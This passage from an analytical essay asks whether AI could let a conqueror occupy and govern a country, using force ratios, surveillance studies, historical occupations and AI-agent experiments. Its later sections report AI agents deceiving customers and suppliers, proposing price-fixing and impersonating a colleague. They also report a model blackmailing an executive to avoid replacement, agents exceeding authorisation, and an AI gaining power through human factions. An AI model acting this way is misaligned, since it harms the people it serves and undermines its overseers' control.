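| Indian forces against Sikh militants in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| British-led forces in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| British forces and police in Northern Ireland | about 20 |

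The occupation of Germany and the UN mission in Cambodia had the same ratio of security forces to inhabitants, with very different results. The US Constabulary, a police-type force that the Army set up after its policy changed in October 1945, had one constable for every 450 Germans. Quinlivan judged it entirely adequate for keeping order and controlling the black market. The UN force in Cambodia had no presence outside the large towns, and he thought it had no plausible ability to coerce or protect anyone. The Germans had lost a war and were hardly resisting, while the Cambodian factions still had their armies. He considered having enough security forces necessary for success, but not sufficient.

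In Malaya, fewer than half of the 111,000 full-time security forces were regular soldiers. The rest were 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables, and there was also a part-time Home Guard of 210,000. Foreign powers have historically filled out their forces largely with local people. NSC 20/1 doubted that Americans would find such people in the Soviet Union.

Quinlivan's 1995 article sets no threshold for success, though many writers credit him with the rule that it takes 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Small Wars Journal, for example, presents the rule as his conclusion from 13 historical cases. Quinlivan called those cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that not all of them ended in victory. The number still became conventional, and the US Army and Marine Corps recommended 20 to 25 per 1,000 in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual. McGrath's *Troop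 Density* compared seven past operations and traced the rule to questionable assumptions.

Other critics object to measuring troop numbers against the whole population. The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies the history of combat, analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War. It found that outcomes were closely related to the number of counterinsurgents per insurgent, and that governments with more than ten counterinsurgents per insurgent nearly always won. Quinlivan rejected this way of counting, quoting the British officer Richard Clutterbuck, who had called it "a dangerous illusion" after Malaya. The institute's result may also partly reflect the effect of winning on the ratio, since losing insurgents desert.

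The disagreement affects how much machines could reduce the force needed. If the force must be proportional to the number of insurgents, surveillance that frightens away half the recruits halves it. If it must be proportional to the population, frightening recruits saves much less, because bridges still need sentries, and machines would have to do the guarding to reduce the force further. Both probably hold in part, since a quiet country needs fewer guards than a rebellious one but still needs some.

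According to *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, foreign armies that try to win over the population need fewer troops per inhabitant than those that rely on coercion, contrary to conventional wisdom. If so, a conqueror would not save soldiers by being harsh. Quinlivan's example of Punjab also suggests this, since even a campaign notorious for disappearances and summary executions needed 115,000 men for 20 million people.

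### Why most occupations have failed

A large enough garrison may keep order without achieving the occupier's aims. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, judged 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars by whether the occupying power secured its long-term interests at an acceptable cost. He counted seven successes, four mixed results and 13 failures. Six of the successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, and the other was the allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat. In his later book of the same title, he counted seven successes in 26 occupations. Edelstein admits that such judgements are subjective, but thinks that changing a few would not alter the pattern.

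His explanation is a dilemma of time. An occupier needs years to change a country, but the longer it stays, the more it provokes nationalist resistance among the occupied and impatience at home. The occupation of Japan began with 450,000 troops and lasted almost seven years. Edelstein identified three conditions that buy the necessary time:

- the population recognises that it needs the occupier's help, usually because war has ruined the country;
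- both sides fear the same outside threat;
- the occupier can credibly promise to leave.

Of the 13 occupations in which people did not need help with rebuilding, 11 failed, while five of the seven in which they wanted it succeeded. The common threat in Germany and Japan was the Soviet Union. John McCloy, who ran the American occupation of West Germany from 1949, recalled that Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where the Russians were close, while people farther away criticised them.

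A defeated Soviet Union would have met the first of these conditions after an attack like TROJAN, if the survivors had been willing to accept help from the people who had bombed them. It would not have shared an outside threat with the Americans, because the Americans themselves would have been the threat. The Americans could have promised to leave if their aims were limited, but a government that wants to rule the world cannot make that promise credibly.

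Edelstein's success rate is a poor guide to permanent conquest because he counted only powers that meant to leave. He excluded Germany's control of France in the Second World War and the Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe. Moscow held Eastern Europe for more than 40 years. Local communists and their police did most of the daily work, and Moscow sent tanks when they failed, as in Hungary in 1956. The Soviet case is closer to what a world-conquering state would attempt, and it shows that a patient and ruthless power can succeed for decades. Machines would help such a power mainly by reducing its casualties, so that its voters and generals would tire of the occupation less quickly.

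### An illustration for the Soviet Union in 1949

The force ratios give a rough estimate of how much work machines would have had to take over in 1949. The required force is the population multiplied by the ratio and divided by 1,000. The share left for machines is the required force minus the available force, divided by the required force.

The Harmon committee's figures imply a Soviet population of about 196 million. Later Soviet statistics put it at 178.5 million at the start of 1950, which would lower every requirement below by about nine per cent. The US Army had about 660,000 soldiers in mid-1949, and all the services together had about 1.6 million people, according to the Defense Department's personnel tables. The table counts only the Army and covers two cases. The first generously assumes that every soldier could have gone to the Soviet Union, and the second that a third of them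 were there at any time. Quinlivan calculated that keeping a third of a force abroad on six-month tours leaves each soldier 12 months between deployments.

| Force ratio | Force required | Share for machines with the whole Army (660,000) | Share for machines with a third of it (220,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, as in occupied Germany | 431,000 | none | 49% |
| 5.7, as in Punjab | 1.12 million | 41% | 80% |
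| 10 | 1.96 million | 66% | 89% |
| 20, as in Malaya | 3.92 million | 83% | 94% |

The table is only an illustration, and its assumptions err in both directions. It treats machines as perfect substitutes for soldiers and leaves out British and other allied troops, as well as any Soviet police who might have changed sides. It also ignores mobilisation. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, so in a full war effort it could in principle have found four million occupiers, although the shortage of people that the Munitions Board forecast suggests how much this would have strained the economy. Soldiers counted in the table would also have been unavailable for Germany, Japan and everywhere else. The Army already had enough soldiers to occupy a docile population, but against resistance like that in Malaya, machines would have had to do at least four-fifths of the work.

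### Surveillance and unrest in China

The best measurements of how AI affects a government's control come from China. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, studied facial recognition there. It used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, then matched them by prefecture, a unit between a province and a county, to almost three million government purchases. These included 28,023 contracts that public security agencies gave to facial-recognition firms. One police contract, in Heilongjiang Province, was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

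Comparing prefectures directly would be misleading, because police buy this technology where they expect trouble. Prefectures with more unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police cannot control. They used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. They then tested whether weather favourable to protest led to less protest where police had already bought more AI.

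An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of variation between places) in police AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other agencies outside public security also had no clear effect, so the result is less likely to merely reflect better-run local governments.

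Although the weather varies almost at random, the amount of AI a police force owns does not, so places that bought more AI may differ in ways the economists could not measure. The result for AI without cameras is also weak, as it is statistically significant at the five per cent level in only two of the four versions reported. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

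They also found that local police hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrols. This is the result that bears most directly on the 1949 illustration, because it concerns police labour. It shows some substitution, but a fall in new hiring falls far short of replacing four-fifths of an existing force. The reductions of a quarter and a half measure how much less often favourable conditions turned into protest. Even if the number of police needed fell by the same proportions, that would cover only the easier rows of the table.

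Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme whose first phase, finished in 2005, combined population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If someone on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them.

Xu compared counties that had completed the system with counties that had not, before and after completion. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in counties with the system, depending on the estimation method. For the second phase, which added street cameras, Xu used records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more activists a year, which Xu describes as almost a doubling of the county average of 0.13.

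One study finds that police hire fewer people after buying AI, while the other finds that surveillance goes with higher spending on security. The studies cover different years and technologies, and Xu's spending figures include courts and prosecutors as well as police. Both results could be true, because a system that identifies more opponents also leads to more arrests, interrogations and trials. Xu argues that a government that cannot tell its committed opponents from people with mild complaints has to spread benefits widely to keep the two groups apart, while a government that can identify its opponents finds it cheaper to arrest them. Counties with the first-phase system did increase welfare spending less than the others.

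The effect on arrests may not last. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the rest. Xu thought that the pilot counties might already have arrested most dissidents, or that citizens might have learned to hide, but had no data to tell which. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that monitoring encourages everyday obedience because people watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying.

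Replacing informers may be easier than replacing patrols. Xu's *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020) describes an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and human surveillance both discouraged students from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to belief in the government's right to rule. The students may have been guarded about their government in any survey, but the reasoning is plausible because surveillance by camera doesn't involve betrayal by a neighbour. Computers can also search far more calls and messages than a staff the size of the Stasi's could read, and a superintelligence could presumably understand them in any language. This is the strongest case for step four in policing, since an occupier that can learn names from telephones has less need to protect informers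 at night.

All this evidence concerns a government that has ruled since 1949 and works in its own language, and it concerns protests, which are far less dangerous to a state than armed resistance. A foreign conqueror with the same equipment would probably do worse. But evidence from before 2021 cannot set an upper limit on what a superintelligence might achieve.

### Surveillance under occupation

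Two present-day occupations are closer to the case of a conqueror. In the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967, the *Washington Post* reported in November 2021 that soldiers were using a smartphone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians and match their faces against a database. The app showed a colour indicating whether to arrest the person, detain him or let him pass. Units competed to take the most photographs, with prizes for the winners. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a related system, Red Wolf, which scanned faces without consent at checkpoints in Hebron and added those it did not recognise to its records. In 2022 the Associated Press reported remote-controlled turrets in Hebron and at the al-Aroub refugee camp that could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helped track the target, and a soldier operated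 the weapon.

Israel's surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank may be the most technically advanced of any occupied people, but it has not removed the need for soldiers. According to Israeli press reports, the army increased its battalions there from 13 to about 25 during 2022, after a series of attacks on Israelis. It might have needed even more troops without the cameras, but nobody has published a comparison that would settle this. The army was also protecting several hundred thousand Israeli settlers, which an occupier without settlers would not have to do.

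In the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupied after its invasion of 2022, the best-documented methods have been databases and in-person coercion. Human Rights Watch's *"We Had No Choice"* (2022) describes "filtration", in which Russian and allied forces photographed and fingerprinted civilians, searched their phones and questioned them about their politics before letting them travel on. In Kherson, the occupiers rerouted internet traffic through Russian networks, where the security services could monitor and censor it. Resistance continued, and in June 2022 a bomb killed Dmytro Savluchenko, an official in the Russian administration there. Russian troops left the city that November because Ukrainian forces had cut their supply lines, so their withdrawal is little evidence of whether they could have policed it indefinitely.

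Filtration depended heavily on manpower, because someone had to take the fingerprints and search the phones. Russia also needed guards, prisons and a good deal of violence, even though it had advantages that an American occupier would have lacked in 1949, including a shared language with much of the population and thousands of local collaborators.

### Enforcement by machine

A camera can identify a man who has broken a curfew, but someone still has to take him home or to jail. Machines lag much further behind people in physical enforcement than in surveillance. Physical enforcement includes arrests, house searches, roadblocks and crowd control.

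The war in Ukraine has been the largest trial of ground robots. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply up to 15,000 of them in 2025, mostly small tracked or wheeled vehicles that carry ammunition forward, bring wounded soldiers back and lay mines. Some carry machine guns. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked a Russian position near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and aerial drones. Human operators steer most of these vehicles by radio, so the robots keep soldiers out of danger but don't necessarily reduce the number needed.

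Policing a street also takes different skills from holding a trench. A robot that can shoot an intruder is far simpler to build than one that can search a flat, calm a crowd or take a frightened witness's statement, tasks that make up much of a police officer's day. The New York police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station from September 2023 and withdrew it about five months later. It could not climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it.

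The number of machines needed is less of an obstacle. In the 1949 illustration, at a ratio of 20 per 1,000, machines would have to do the work of about 3.3 million soldiers. A machine that could do everything a soldier does, round the clock, might replace two or three soldiers working in shifts, so between one and two million machines would be enough, apart from spares. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024. A large industrial economy could therefore build such a force if it knew how to make the machines. No existing robot has a constable's dexterity and judgement, but a superintelligence might help to design one.

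A conqueror could avoid the problem by killing people instead of arresting them. Facial recognition combined with small armed drones would make it possible to punish one named person from a distance, which the atomic bomb could never do. That would remove one of Schelling's obstacles to ruling by threat, because obedient people would have a reason to expect safety. Such a threat might work horribly well for enforcing a ban, such as a curfew or a prohibition on carrying weapons. It works less well when the ruler wants people to do something, such as repair a locomotive properly, because careless work is hard to distinguish from incompetence and killing a mechanic leaves one fewer person to do repairs. Each killing also gives a family a reason to resist.

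### False matches, evasion and sabotage

Punishing named people deters others only if the names are usually right. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the 196 million Soviet citizens in the illustration was an active resister, and that software flagged 90 per cent of resisters and wrongly flagged one per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 176,000 resisters and nearly two million innocent people, so about one flag in twelve would be correct. Even if the false rate were ten times lower, the software would flag slightly more innocent people than resisters. Police would have to check each name, which takes labour, or punish people on the flag alone, which would bring back the indiscriminate violence that Kalyvas thought self-defeating.

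The error rate may be higher for a foreign ruler. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have this gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data matter. A conqueror can close such a gap by collecting photographs of the conquered, as Israeli soldiers did with Blue Wolf. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer errors from the same evidence, but it could not recover a fact that left no trace in any record.

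People also adapt to surveillance. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 wore masks and carried umbrellas, and in August they cut down lampposts fitted with sensors and cameras, which they suspected the police would use to identify them. Resisters can leave their phones at home and pass messages by hand. A ruler can respond by treating a missing phone or a covered face as suspicious, but this catches innocent people as well as careful resisters, including anyone whose phone battery has died.

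Machines can also be attacked. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the towers that relayed signals from cameras and remote-controlled machine guns along the fence around Gaza. Its fighters then broke through in dozens of places. The Israeli army had relied on the barrier and kept relatively few troops behind it. Destroying one relay tower can disable many cameras and guns at once, whereas sentry posts must be knocked out one by one. Backup links and independent power supplies reduce this danger, but they also need mechanics, spare parts and guards.

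The Golden Shield depended on systems the Chinese state already had, including working electricity, identity checks in hotels, stations and ticket offices, and a register with each resident's photograph, address and household. Bombing 70 cities in the USSR would have destroyed much of the Soviet equivalent, along with the paper records that matched names to faces. A conqueror who took a country intact could use its registers and networks from the first day, if the clerks and engineers who ran them came to work.

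## Administering a conquered country through officials or AI systems

When the Americans landed in Japan in 1945, Allied bombing had left nearly nine million people homeless, and the national system for distributing food had collapsed. But the cabinet, parliament and bureaucracy were still functioning and ready to cooperate, according to *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003), a RAND study of seven occupations and interventions. Most Japanese still supported Emperor Hirohito. The United States had few people who knew both the language and the technical work of government, so on the eve of the occupation it had decided to rule through the existing officials.

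### Japan and Germany after 1945

General Douglas MacArthur, the supreme commander, set up a headquarters in Tokyo with nine sections that roughly matched the Japanese ministries. The sections wrote directives that set out tasks in broad terms and sent them to a liaison office staffed by Japan's Foreign Ministry. Japanese officials worked out the details, parliament debated the legislation, and governors and mayors carried out the resulting measures. American teams in the prefectures watched and reported back. MacArthur could bypass this system if he had to, because his instructions of September 1945, preserved in State Department records, allowed him to act directly and to use force.

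Few Americans administered occupied Japan, which had about 72 million people. Headquarters employed 1,550 officers and civilians in April 1946 and about 3,500 at its peak in 1948, when only about a quarter of them worked on the reform programme. The Japanese even did most of the disarmament themselves. The army and navy ministries, under new names, discharged their own men, while American patrols and inspection teams looked for hidden weapons.

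In his *Statement Issued by the Supreme Commander* (1945), dated 17 September, MacArthur said that direct military government might have taken "several million troops", because the Americans would have had to replace hundreds of thousands of people in professional and lower posts. He now expected to need no more than 200,000 men within six months. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, cabled that the White House and the State Department feared the statement's effect on conscription and on the American position in the Far East. At the end of 1945 the United States still had 354,675 troops in Japan.

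MacArthur used the same reasoning to protect Hirohito from trial as a war criminal. The National Diet Library's *Telegram, MacArthur to Eisenhower* (2003) records his warning in January 1946 that charging the emperor would mean a longer occupation with more soldiers and civilians. Time's *Reunion at the Waldorf* reported that he later said trying and executing Hirohito would have required another million troops. These round numbers come from a general defending his own decisions, so they are good evidence that he thought cooperation greatly reduced the number of troops needed, but poor evidence of the size of the reduction.

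In Germany the Americans had also planned to work through an existing government, but according to HistoryNet, state and local government collapsed as the Allies advanced. Lieutenant General Lucius Clay, who headed the military government, said the idea of using working ministries "had ceased to have reality". On 5 June 1945 the Allies assumed all the powers of the German state, down to those of the municipalities.

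| | Japan | American zone of Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants | about 72 million | 16 million (Dobbins and colleagues) to over 20 million (HistoryNet) |
| American troops in 1945 | 354,675 in December | 1,622,000 in May |
| American administrators | about 3,500 at headquarters, 1948 | 12,000 in military government, 1945 |
| Inhabitants per administrator | about 20,600 | about 1,300 to 1,700 |

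The table exaggerates the difference. The Japanese figure leaves out the local teams, and the 1.6 million men in Germany were the army that had just won the war, not a force sized for an occupation. By the end of 1946 their number had fallen to about 200,000. Still, the Americans needed several times as many administrators per inhabitant in Germany, where they had no government to work through, as in Japan.

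The Americans governed their zone of Germany directly only briefly. By the autumn of 1945 they had appointed German administrations in its states, and by the end of June 1946, according to the U.S. Army's official history, their field detachments only observed and advised German agencies. They had too few staff to do the work themselves. In the purge of Nazis, for example, the law made 3.6 million people in the zone liable to a charge, far more than the Americans could try, so German tribunals did most of the work under American supervision. By the count in *America's Role in Nation-Building*, the tribunals tried 887,252 people and convicted 117,523, most of them in the lower categories of guilt.

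Governing through Japanese officials also meant leaving most of them in office. The purge removed 210,000 people from public life, but only 1,809 of them were bureaucrats, who carried out the purge themselves. The Japanese government did not always do as MacArthur wished. The cabinet resigned in October 1945 rather than carry out his order to free political prisoners and lift restrictions on speech, though its successor quickly complied. When the government's draft of a new constitution disappointed him, his own staff wrote one in about two weeks. MacArthur could overrule Japanese officials on only a few matters like these, because he had too few people even to know what they were doing.

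By the end of 1947 even this economical kind of rule looked expensive. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, wrote in his *Résumé of World Situation* (1947) that the effort to contain the Soviet Union had stretched American resources "dangerously far". He listed the occupations of Japan and of parts of Germany and Austria among the burdens, thought they were becoming harder to sustain as the war receded, and wanted West Europeans, including the Germans, to take over part of the load. Kennan had a reason to stress the strain because he was arguing for a change of policy, but he was writing when only the United States had atomic weapons, about populations that hardly resisted.

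### Indirect rule and its limits

Historians call this way of governing indirect rule. The British colonial governor Frederick Lugard made it a doctrine in Northern Nigeria, where from 1900 he left Muslim emirs, whose authority people already recognised, to collect taxes and judge cases under the supervision of a few British residents. It worked much less well in the south-east, where most Igbo communities had no chiefs. The British appointed some by warrant, and these warrant chiefs had no authority except what the British gave them. Many used the post to enrich themselves. In November 1929 an agent of a warrant chief began counting a village's women and livestock. The women concluded that the British meant to tax them, and tens of thousands of women joined protests in which they attacked the chiefs' courts. Police and soldiers killed more than 50 of them.

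In a comment on KatjaGrace's reading-group post, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that local rebels helped the Spanish conquer Mexico and Peru, and argued that an AI system seeking power could likewise work through human factions, perhaps as adviser to one of them. Another reader had pointed out that the rebels joined mistakenly believing they would stay in a favoured position afterwards. People who know this history may be harder to recruit, though those who hate their present rulers may not care.

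Whether officials survive a war depends on more than how heavily their country is bombed. Japan endured some of the heaviest bombing in history, including two atomic bombs, but kept its government because it surrendered before anyone invaded the main islands. Germany fought on until foreign armies had crossed almost the whole country, and lost its government. In Baghdad in April 2003, looters did more damage to the ministries than American aircraft had. The occupation authority then barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs and disbanded the army, and some of the unemployed soldiers joined the insurgency.

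Japan's case therefore weakens the claim that bombing necessarily leaves a conqueror with no officials to govern through. But the Soviet Union was highly centralised, and the cities on TROJAN's target list held its ministries, party offices and records, along with the people who knew how to use them.

An AI system could help a conqueror in this position by replacing the missing officials or by helping a few foreigners supervise the ones who remained.

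### The work of an administration

Rationing illustrates what administering a conquered country would involve, whether through officials or AI systems. A ration office has to know who lives in each household, which means registering births, deaths and moves. It has to distinguish a miner, who gets extra food, from someone who falsely claims to be one. Families have a reason not to report a death, because the dead person's ration card still buys bread. The office must settle disputes between neighbours, and between shopkeepers and customers, by predictable rules. It will also make mistakes, such as striking a living child off the list, and needs a way to learn of them and correct them before the child goes hungry. Taxing, conscripting workers, allocating housing and settling land claims all need similar records and judgement.

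Foreign rulers are bad at administering a conquered country for reasons that have little to do with their intelligence. Few of them know the language, and they lack the local knowledge that nobody has written down. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), described how governments simplify a country to rule it, imposing fixed surnames, standard measures and maps of who owns which field. The simplified version omits much of what makes a village work, such as a custom that lets widows graze their animals on a neighbour's land after the harvest. A local official who knows the custom can bend the rules to allow it, but a foreign official enforces the boundaries on the map and causes unexpected trouble.

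A third difficulty is that officials have purposes of their own. Economists call it the principal–agent problem: the difficulty of getting those who carry out orders to do what the person giving them wants. The agent usually knows more than the principal about what is happening, and the principal sees only part of what the agent does. Gary Becker and George Stigler gave a simple account of the case of officials who take bribes in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). In a simplified version, an official earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. Someone offers him a bribe worth b, and if he takes it he has a probability p of losing his job. He does better by staying honest only if

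b < p(w − v).

Suppose an official could earn 100 elsewhere and is offered a bribe worth 20. A ruler who catches half of all bribes has to pay him a little over 140 to keep him honest, while a ruler who catches one in ten has to pay more than 300. A foreign conqueror tends to catch few bribes. He cannot read the ledgers and does not know, for example, that the tax collector's brother-in-law owns the mill that paid no tax. He must therefore pay high wages, tolerate a lot of theft or send more of his own people to watch. This calculation also leaves out patriotism. An official who loses files because he hates the occupier is not weighing a bribe against a wage, so raising his pay may only fund his resistance.

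An AI system that could read every ledger, letter and bank record in the country would raise p considerably, and this may be the most plausible way for AI to help a foreign ruler administer the country. Current language models translate Russian or Japanese well enough for routine correspondence, which would have relieved the worst American shortage of 1945. Some evidence suggests that closer auditing by humans helps. In a field experiment on more than 600 Indonesian village road projects, Benjamin Olken (2007) found that raising the chance of a government audit from four per cent to certainty cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. Much still went missing, and officials gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which auditors found harder to object to.

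### Bostrom on loyal parts

In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom suggested that an AI system might avoid the problem. He observed that human organisations lose some of the benefits of size to bureaucratic inefficiency and to agents who do not share the organisation's aims. The modules of an AI system need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. A system with "perfectly loyal parts" would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire away or bribe.

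He was explaining how a leading AI project might keep its secrets and pursue long-term plans undetected. He did not apply the point to conquered countries, but it readily extends to them. A conqueror who could run a million copies of one competent AI clerk, all fluent in the local language and without local family ties, would not depend on the country's existing officials and would have no reason to spare the guilty ones. A conqueror in MacArthur's position could replace the hundreds of thousands of people in the lower posts without sending anyone across the Pacific.

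The argument for governing through AI assumes that the system can do an official's job, that its copies work towards the same end, and that this end is the ruler's. Bostrom claimed only that the parts of such a system need not disagree with one another. He devoted much of the rest of *Superintelligence* to the danger that the whole system would have aims its makers did not intend.

### AI agents in charge of shops and offices

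Researchers have begun to test the first assumption on a small scale with AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, for example by sending emails, editing files or changing prices. In Project Vend, from March to April 2025, the American AI company Anthropic let a copy of its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers and ordered from wholesalers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

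Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to customers who asked, and for a time directed payments to an account that did not exist. At the end of March it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and on 1 April it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

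The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. With newer models, a system for tracking customers and fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, the shop mostly made a profit. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy was useful. It also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline, but Seymour approved requests for refunds, credit and other leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude models, so the supervisor was lenient in much the same way as its subordinate. Officials' loyalty does not help a government much if they all make the same mistakes.

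Andon Labs also built a simulated version of the task, Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which lets researchers compare models. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 for a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over many months. In the first tests, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200, against $844 for the one person who tried. It was also erratic, and in one run the agent mistook the daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

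A harder edition simulates a full year and includes suppliers who cheat. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average, far more than earlier models but far less than the $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it promised customers refunds that it did not send and gave suppliers false information to get better prices. In a version where several agents competed, it proposed that they fix prices together. If a ruler ordered such an agent to maximise a district's tax receipts, it might do so by defrauding the people who lived there.

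Office work involves more variety. TheAgentCompany (Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a software firm with its own documents, project-tracking software and chat system, where a language model plays the agent's colleagues. Agents try 175 tasks in programming, project management, personnel, finance and administration. The best agent in the first tests completed 24 per cent of them, but only one of the 12 finance tasks and none of the administrative ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30 per cent overall. When one agent could not find the person it needed to ask, it gave another user that person's name and carried on. In a ration office, this would be like a clerk, rather than a member of the public, making a false entry in the register.

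Newer models have overtaken the ones that produced these scores, and later tests show how fast the quality of individual pieces of work has risen. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), experienced professionals from 44 occupations, several of them in government, rated a model's work against a human expert's in blind comparisons. At the launch in September 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good in just under half of the cases. OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. But much of an administrator's difficulty lies in getting documents and dealing with disputes, and GDPval supplied most of the necessary documents with each task and did not test how models handle disputes over the results.

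### Agents inside AI companies and governments

The largest experiments in delegation are probably inside the AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than one per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

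Even if the figures are right, software is unusually easy to delegate because engineers can run tests on a program and can undo a bad change in minutes. There is no comparable test for whether an eviction is wrongful.

Governments have moved more cautiously. The US Government Accountability Office found in July 2025 that 11 federal agencies had reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier, and that uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. Many of these uses helped clerks with tasks such as summarising documents. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of Copilot and found no evidence that the time saved had made people more productive.

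Albania went further, at least in name, in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Three months later prosecutors had the director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The order was not a conviction, and the allegations did not concern Diella's own decisions. But they illustrate a weakness in the case for incorruptible software, since the people who build the system, choose its data and decide when to follow its advice may still take bribes.

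The best-documented failure of automated administration is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by comparing people's claims with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no fortnightly figures, it divided the year's income evenly. A man who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six therefore seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed. The government sent him a demand for money and left him to prove that he did not owe it. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

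A better system would not have averaged the income, and a superintelligence presumably would not make such a crude error. But the mistake came to light because recipients complained, journalists publicised their cases, and lawyers went to court. Late in 2019 the government conceded that it had no legal basis for such debts, though officials had received legal warnings years earlier. Under an occupation, the people who suffer from an error may be afraid to report it, and the ruler then doesn't learn of it.

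### Keeping an agent to its orders

Bostrom's other two assumptions concern loyalty. If every clerk is a copy of one system, a ruler no longer has to worry about a million clerks being tempted separately, but he has to be sure of that one system, and he has less to hold over it because it has no salary to lose. Its owner can retrain it or switch it off, but only if he notices that something is wrong. The probability that he notices, p in Becker and Stigler's model, falls again as the system comes to understand the administration better than he does.

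Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 models from several companies behave when their instructions and their situation conflict. Researchers gave the models control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and in 37 per cent when explicitly instructed not to do such things. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options and knew of no such case in real use, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office. The result is still a problem for a ruler who governs through AI systems, because the model sometimes disobeyed a direct order.

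In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. This is a new form of the principal–agent problem. An agent that exceeds its instructions to finish a task may be trying to help, like a zealous tax inspector who breaks into a warehouse. OpenAI's supervision worked in this case, since it found the fault before release. But it ran the tests in conditions it controlled, and it could delay a product launch far more easily than a conqueror could delay governing.

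Identical agents also fail together. A corrupt official in one province does not affect the others, but a flaw in a shared model affects every office that uses it at once, and an enemy who learned to exploit it could do so everywhere. A ruler could reduce the risk by using different models to check one another, as governments use auditors to check departments. But he would then have to control several agents with possibly different aims, and would lose some of the unity that made AI clerks attractive.

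### When the public does not cooperate

The people in these experiments mostly wanted them to work. Claudius's customers enjoyed teasing it, but they also wanted their snacks, and the simulated colleagues in TheAgentCompany answered when an agent asked the right question. In 2026 Andon Labs let an agent called Luna run a real shop in San Francisco and recruit human staff, who could resign if they disliked their employer.

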